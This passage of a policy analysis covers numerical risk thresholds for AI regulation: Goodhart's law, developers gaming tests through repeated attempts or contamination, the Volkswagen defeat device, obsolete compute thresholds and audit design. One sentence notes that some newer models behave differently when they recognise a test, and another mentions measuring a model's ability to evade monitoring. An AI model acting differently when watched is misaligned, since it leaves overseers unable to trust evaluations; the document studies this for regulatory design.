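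The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) might still lead companies to adopt similar limits. It says that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If most developers adopted a numerical limit, a developer without one would find it harder to defend its position, but there is little such pressure while most thresholds are vague.

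The European Commission had still not requested a standard for these models in October 2026, as European Parliament Research noted. That month the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret another part of the code. The report explains how a company should divide four responsibilities for managing risk among its staff, which is a process requirement.

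SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Its definition of such a risk sets thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but it doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability for such an incident. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so violations are harder to prove when the framework is vague than when it sets precise limits. Anterola and colleagues confirm that the law has no penalty for failing to meet a shared minimum.

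### Is it too early for a number?

The strongest reason to wait is the lack of data. Insurers can price fire risk because they have records of many fires, but AI has caused few large disasters. This is a good argument against a single decisive number for biological weapons, but a weaker one for hacking, where records of ordinary crime exist and public access to Mythos Preview would exceed the $1 billion limit even under the lowest estimate of cybercrime. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting data on near misses and small incidents, and relying more on risk thresholds as estimates improve.

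People also disagree about how much risk to accept. Existing limits on the probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. But a company that releases a model has already accepted some level of risk for everyone else, and a published limit would at least let people dispute that level.

A calculated threshold can also look more exact than it is, and companies can exploit the uncertainty. If a developer divides an attack into five steps and lowers the estimate for each by a fifth, the overall estimate falls by two-thirds, though no single estimate looks unreasonable. Koessler and colleagues propose having different assessors estimate each step, so that none of them controls the result. A rule could also require developers to report the full range of estimates and specify whether the upper or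 lower end must meet the limit.

Koessler and colleagues think the case for a threshold is strongest for single events that cause large-scale harm, where no other company stands between the developer and the victims. Some critics object that AI resembles electricity, and that its makers can't foresee or answer for every use, but a threshold doesn't have to cover every use.

A published test on biological weapons could help people who want to build such weapons, and developers could train their models to do well on any published test. A standard could instead include the scoring method and the threshold while a government institute kept the tasks secret. Outside scientists would then have trouble judging whether the test measures anything dangerous, so the institute would need to let some of them examine it in confidence.

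### Who could set the number?

Koessler et al. and Campos et al. agree that public authorities have the best claim to decide how much risk society should bear. For example, the US aviation regulator already limits catastrophic aircraft failures to one per billion flight hours. Legislators could set a similar limit on harm from AI, but they would be a poor choice to set test scores, since a law containing the 60% Cybench score would already need amending.

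Standards committees could specify how to run the tests, including the number of attempts and the token budget. They have a weaker claim to decide how many deaths are acceptable. European committees also have no request to work from.

Government institutes can run dangerous tests in private and revise them as models improve. They may also have intelligence about attackers that companies lack. But the UK institute that tested Mythos Preview can't stop a release, and Anterola and colleagues know of no body that can enforce a shared minimum.

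Developers know their models best and could agree on a threshold without waiting for a law. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", which a shared minimum would help with. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded allowed both Anthropic and OpenAI to consider competitors' weaker safeguards when judging their own. But companies are likely to agree only on what the least cautious of them will accept. For example, the proposed minimum for AI research had to fit all three companies' wording and ended up more permissive than Anthropic's own threshold.

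The most workable arrangement is probably for legislators to set the limit on harm and for an institute to translate that limit into test scores, which it could update without a new law. The institute would need the companies' test data and the power to delay a release.

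## What happens to a numerical threshold after it is written into a rule?

A well-chosen threshold in a rule can later fail through gaming or obsolescence. Gaming raises a product's score without improving the property the score is meant to measure. For example, a provider could game a threshold of 95% sensitivity by training its X-ray software on the test images. A threshold becomes obsolete, even without misconduct, when products or circumstances change until it no longer indicates what the drafters intended. If every product on the market honestly exceeds 99% sensitivity, a 95% threshold no longer identifies good software.

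### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this. In its basic model, a regulator cares about a goal but can see only an imperfect measure of it, and accepts whatever scores above a threshold.

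| Variant | Why the measure stops tracking the goal | Example with the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting high scores also selects lucky errors | A product passes partly because the test images happened to suit it |
| Extremal | The relationship breaks down at extreme values | Software that flags almost every image has superb sensitivity but leaves the queue unsorted |
| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing the goal | Products trained on images from many hospitals tend to be better, so a provider adds one image from each of 50 hospitals |
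| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the measure | A provider trains its software on the test images |

The regressional variant is unavoidable whenever the measure contains any error. Suppose the true safety of models varies around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and a test adds random error of the same size. Models that score above 2 will have an average score of about 2.6 but an average true safety of 1.3. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to beat because ordinary Bayesian statistics can handle it. In this example, the best estimate of a model's true safety is half its score.

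Deliberate exploitation is harder to correct, and a higher threshold can make it worse. Suppose one developer in 1,000 has found a trick that gives any model a perfect score. About 8% of models without the trick score above 2, so a threshold of 2 means only about 1% of passes come from the trick. If the regulator raises the threshold to 5, only one in 5,000 models without the trick passes, and the trick accounts for about 83% of passes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove more generally that whether pushing a measure too far is useless or harmful to the goal depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal is distributed. Goodhart's law is more likely to apply when the gap can be very large.

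### Passing on the twentieth attempt

A provider can also beat a threshold with luck and persistence. Take a model of average safety, with a true value of 0, and a test whose random error has a standard deviation of 1. If the pass threshold is 2, the model passes about 2.3% of single tests. If the provider takes the test 20 times, with independent errors, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.977²⁰ ≈ 0.37

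or about 37%. Every score is genuine, and the provider only has to leave out the failures. It could also submit 20 slightly different versions of the model, none safer than the others, and release the one that passed.

Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people vote on anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Meta announced a variant tuned for conversation, which ranked second, but the downloadable version ranked 32nd when it joined the leaderboard. Voters may have really preferred the tuned variant, so the gap may not be entirely due to luck, but that variant's rank was a poor guide to the released model.

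Developers can also train on test material, sometimes by accident, because benchmark questions circulate on the internet. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) checked for this using about 1,000 new problems written to match a popular benchmark. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of a drop. A pass threshold on the old benchmark would therefore have favoured some weaker models.

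*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) treated its models as too weak to manipulate a measure on purpose. Some newer models behave differently when they recognise a test, so a high score may be misleading even if the developer is honest.

### Cars built for the test

Other industries have a longer record of gaming. Coglianese's *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose diesel cars had software that detected the official emissions test and turned on the full emission controls only then.

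Volkswagen installed software known as a "defeat device" in about 11 million cars, which in normal driving emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to Forensic Legibility's *Vehicle Emissions Credential Authority Failure Through Defeat Device Software at Volkswagen*. The company evaded the American standards for seven years, according to The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*. The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* notes that the law already expressly banned such devices. The ban made it possible to punish Volkswagen, but the cheating was exposed only when researchers outside the government measured the cars' emissions on the road.

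Coglianese and Nash, in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*, compare the $14.7 billion judgment against Volkswagen with a similar American case from 1998, in which makers of heavy-duty diesel engines agreed to pay $83 million. Their engines met the limits in a laboratory test that included little steady motorway driving. On the motorway, the engines' software saved fuel but increased emissions.

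Crash tests show that a manufacturer can game a measure without breaking any law. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, began testing what happens when the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars, and many earned the top rating of "good". In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with that rating. Only one would have earned "good" again, while three would have been rated "acceptable", two "marginal" and one "poor".

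These ratings are not legal thresholds, but they help to sell cars, so manufacturers had a reason to concentrate on the tested side. The driver's side did become stronger, whereas the emissions of Volkswagen's cars on the road did not improve. The institute began publishing passenger-side ratings the following year, which was an easy remedy once it knew what to look for.

### Thresholds for computing power

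Thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, are becoming obsolete for a different reason. They are trigger thresholds, which determine which developers have further duties. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶. Legislators chose compute because developers can calculate it before testing a model, and because more compute had generally produced more capable models.

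That relationship has weakened. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These include models that set new performance benchmarks, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. The totals include the later stages of training, according to a clarification by Anthropic reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 also counts those stages.

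In a statement that Willison (2025) quoted in March 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but that the company expected its future models to be "much bigger". They may well have been bigger, but most of the 2026 models still didn't cross that threshold.

Efficiency gains compound quickly. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later and would drop below the EU's threshold in the third year, even if nobody tried to evade the rule. A developer could also deliberately stop just short of the threshold, but there is no sign that Anthropic did so.

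Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company had recommended a training-compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June 2026. He described the 10²⁶ threshold it had accepted when it supported SB 53 as a starting point. He added that the higher threshold, used alone, had left an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face outside the rules, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believed the company trained its models more efficiently.

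The investor David Sacks raised the opposite objection in October 2026, saying that a draft US bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ would eventually cover much smaller companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Both objections can be right, because cheaper computing will push more small companies with ordinary models over a fixed threshold, while better algorithms let the most capable models stay below it. Raising the threshold would exempt more of those small companies but also miss more of the most capable models, and lowering it would have the reverse effect.

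### A substitute with its own weakness

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree not to go below a given pretraining loss until they have reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training, and a lower loss usually means a more capable model. One advantage of loss over compute is that it reflects gains in efficiency, as a METR employee noted in a comment quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

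Kaplan replied that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and act as an assistant. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model and a much lower score, 137 against 149. (The companies measure loss on different data, and the index scores come from tests with varying settings.)

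Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone might lead developers to shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which could bring its own safety risks. Capabilities would then still grow while everyone obeyed the limit, an example of Goodhart's law. Anthropic instead proposes combining three measures: a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and the share of the work on new systems that AI does. Gaming three measures is harder than gaming one, though a rule would have to specify what happens when they give conflicting results.

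### Benchmarks that fill up

Test scores measure capability more directly than compute does, but a threshold based on them can become outdated even faster. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that in August 2025 he expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

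Todd was more bullish than most forecasters. He thinks he went wrong partly because he misjudged how steady progress looks on a percentage scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% can be as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score keeps doubling, it takes four doublings to go from 2% to 32%, and one more to reach 64%. A committee that sees a score of 2% may therefore think it has years to spare when it has only a few doublings.

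Forecasts of AI progress are sometimes accurate, but a committee can't know in advance which of its forecasts will be wrong. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the hacking exercises that appeared in one of the proposed frontier thresholds.

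Errors in a benchmark also limit how high a model can legitimately score. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best score rose from 43.9% in 2020 to 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93% without cheating, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A pass threshold of 95% on MMLU would therefore accept only models that had memorised the benchmark's wrong answers.

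A threshold can remain useful after saturation. A pass threshold that every product exceeds no longer helps buyers choose, but it would still exclude any product that fell below it. A trigger threshold for a dangerous capability may be working as intended when every new model crosses it, since every new model may need the safeguards. The trigger threshold becomes obsolete if the score no longer corresponds to the same danger, for instance because companies have fixed the kinds of weakness that the hacking exercises test.

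### Making tests harder to game

Keeping a test secret can stop developers from training on its material. Secrecy helps much less against repeated attempts, because developers learn something about the test from each score and can keep whichever changes raise it. It also doesn't stop a model from detecting that it is being tested. Volkswagen's software could easily detect the official emissions test because the test followed a fixed pattern that no ordinary journey would reproduce.

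The EU responded to the diesel scandal with tests on real roads, where a car's software can't easily detect a test. But weather and traffic make these tests less repeatable, so the rules at first allowed new car models to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides. A less predictable test of an AI model may likewise need a wider tolerance or more runs.

Rotating the questions makes memorised answers useless, provided that the threshold keeps its meaning from one test to the next. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, offers a way to adjust it. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

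1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

A model that gets 60% on the old test has an ability about 0.4 above the difficulty of the questions. If the new questions are 0.6 harder, the same model should get about 45%, so the threshold should drop from 60% to 45%. The *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* relies on this method. Someone has to run enough models on both tests to estimate the difference in difficulty. If some of those models were trained on the old questions, the new test will look harder than it is, and the threshold will end up too low.

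A regulator could address the 37% chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts by allowing only one official test per version, or by raising the threshold to about 3.05, which brings that chance back to 2.3%. But either rule can reject good models. A model with a true value of 3 has a 16% chance of failing a single test with a threshold of 2, and it would fail more than half the time with a threshold of 3.05.

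Averaging works better than either. If the provider must take four tests and report the mean, the random error halves. The average model's chance of passing drops from 2.3% to about 0.003%, and the good model's chance of failing drops from 16% to 2.3%. This only works if the errors are independent, so the four tests can't all use the same questions. The provider would also have to register each official attempt before it starts, or it could abandon the bad runs. IDx accepted similar constraints when it locked its eye software before the trial and let a contractor hold the results.

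The incentive reverses for a trigger threshold, because the developer then wants a low score. Suppose a model has a true value of 2.5 and the trigger is 2. A single test will give a score below the trigger 31% of the time, and a developer that runs five tests has an 84% chance of getting at least one such score. If the rule instead counts any score above the trigger, developers have a reason to test as little as possible. A fixed minimum number of tests, with a rule for combining the scores, avoids both problems.

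Coglianese and colleagues describe an American agency that responds to patterns instead of isolated results. It gives firms periodic risk ratings, asks for corrections after two consecutive "risky" ratings, and takes more control of facilities as their risk level rises. Waiting for a second bad rating limits the damage from a false alarm. For a model that could cause a catastrophe, however, waiting might do more harm than acting on a false alarm.

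### Keeping the number current

A threshold set relative to a baseline moves when the baseline does, without anyone amending the rule. Japan's Top Runner programme bases efficiency targets for appliances on the best products already on the market, so the targets rise as technology improves. A standard for X-ray software could similarly require each product to miss no more than twice as many urgent cases as the best certified product.

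Relative thresholds are much less suitable for dangerous capabilities. If a model needs extra safeguards only when it is far more capable than its rivals, the whole industry can become more dangerous without any model triggering them. Relative compute thresholds can also miss efficient models. A rule that covered only training runs using at least a tenth of the largest run's compute would spare the small companies Sacks worries about, but it would not cover a model that matched the leaders with a hundredth of their compute.

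Expiry dates force someone to review the number. The period before expiry has to be short, since FrontierMath scores went from 2% to 94% in less than two years, whereas ISO reviews its standards every five years. The default after expiry matters as much as the date. If the requirement lapses, companies that dislike it only have to delay its replacement to avoid it. If the old number stays in force until the committee adopts a new one, the expiry date achieves little. A stricter default, such as treating every new model as above the threshold until someone renews it, gives the industry a reason to help with the revision. But it would also punish companies for a committee's delays, which have been considerable in Europe.

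Delegated power lets an agency change the number without a new law. The AI Act gives the European Commission this power over the compute threshold, partly so that it can respond to better algorithms, and the European Parliament and the Council can object to a change. An outdated threshold is also less harmful because the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and a provider above it can argue that its model poses no such risk.

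California has a weaker arrangement, in which its Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The law has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report. If other states copy a numerical threshold into their own laws, each legislature will have to correct it separately.

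Delegation seems the best of these remedies for obsolescence, because an agency can act on a disclosure like Kaplan's within months. But an agency that can tighten a threshold quickly can also loosen it quickly under pressure from industry or a new government. Requiring the agency to publish its evidence before each change would make giving in to such pressure harder. The agency also needs to obtain that evidence, and developers usually keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons.

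### Paperwork as a score

Process requirements can fail in the same ways as numerical thresholds, even though they have no score to inflate. Auditors mostly see documents, which are also an imperfect measure of what a company does. An auditor who prefers the best documents will therefore, to some extent, favor companies that write well.

A company can produce a misleading file without lying. Coglianese and colleagues summarised a workshop at which one participant warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which firms present their models and data so that a plan looks sound, though a disinterested examiner would find problems. The warning was about predictions of performance, such as computer models of rare accidents, but a developer could do the same in a safety case.

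Repeated attempts are a problem for audits too. A company that fails an audit can usually correct its records and try again, or approach another certifier. If an auditor has an 80% chance of spotting an empty process, the company has a 20% chance of getting past one auditor and a 67% chance of getting past at least one of five who judge independently. A public register of failed audits would help, as a register of failed tests would.

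Language models make this kind of gaming easier. A careless company once had to spend weeks on a convincing risk file, and some would not have bothered. It can now get a draft in minutes, so auditors can infer less about a company from the fact that it has a file. They can respond much as test designers do, by choosing records without notice, questioning the engineers, and asking which product changes followed from a listed hazard. These checks cost more than reading files, so a committee that wants certifiers to compete on more than price has to write them into the standard.

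Process requirements go out of date less easily, because a duty to look for hazards carries over to each new model. But the lists of hazards and controls attached to that duty can go out of date, and so can the limits a provider sets for itself. If the X-ray company chose a minimum sensitivity of 80% when that was a good result and never revised it, its certificate would look the same after every competitor had reached 95%.
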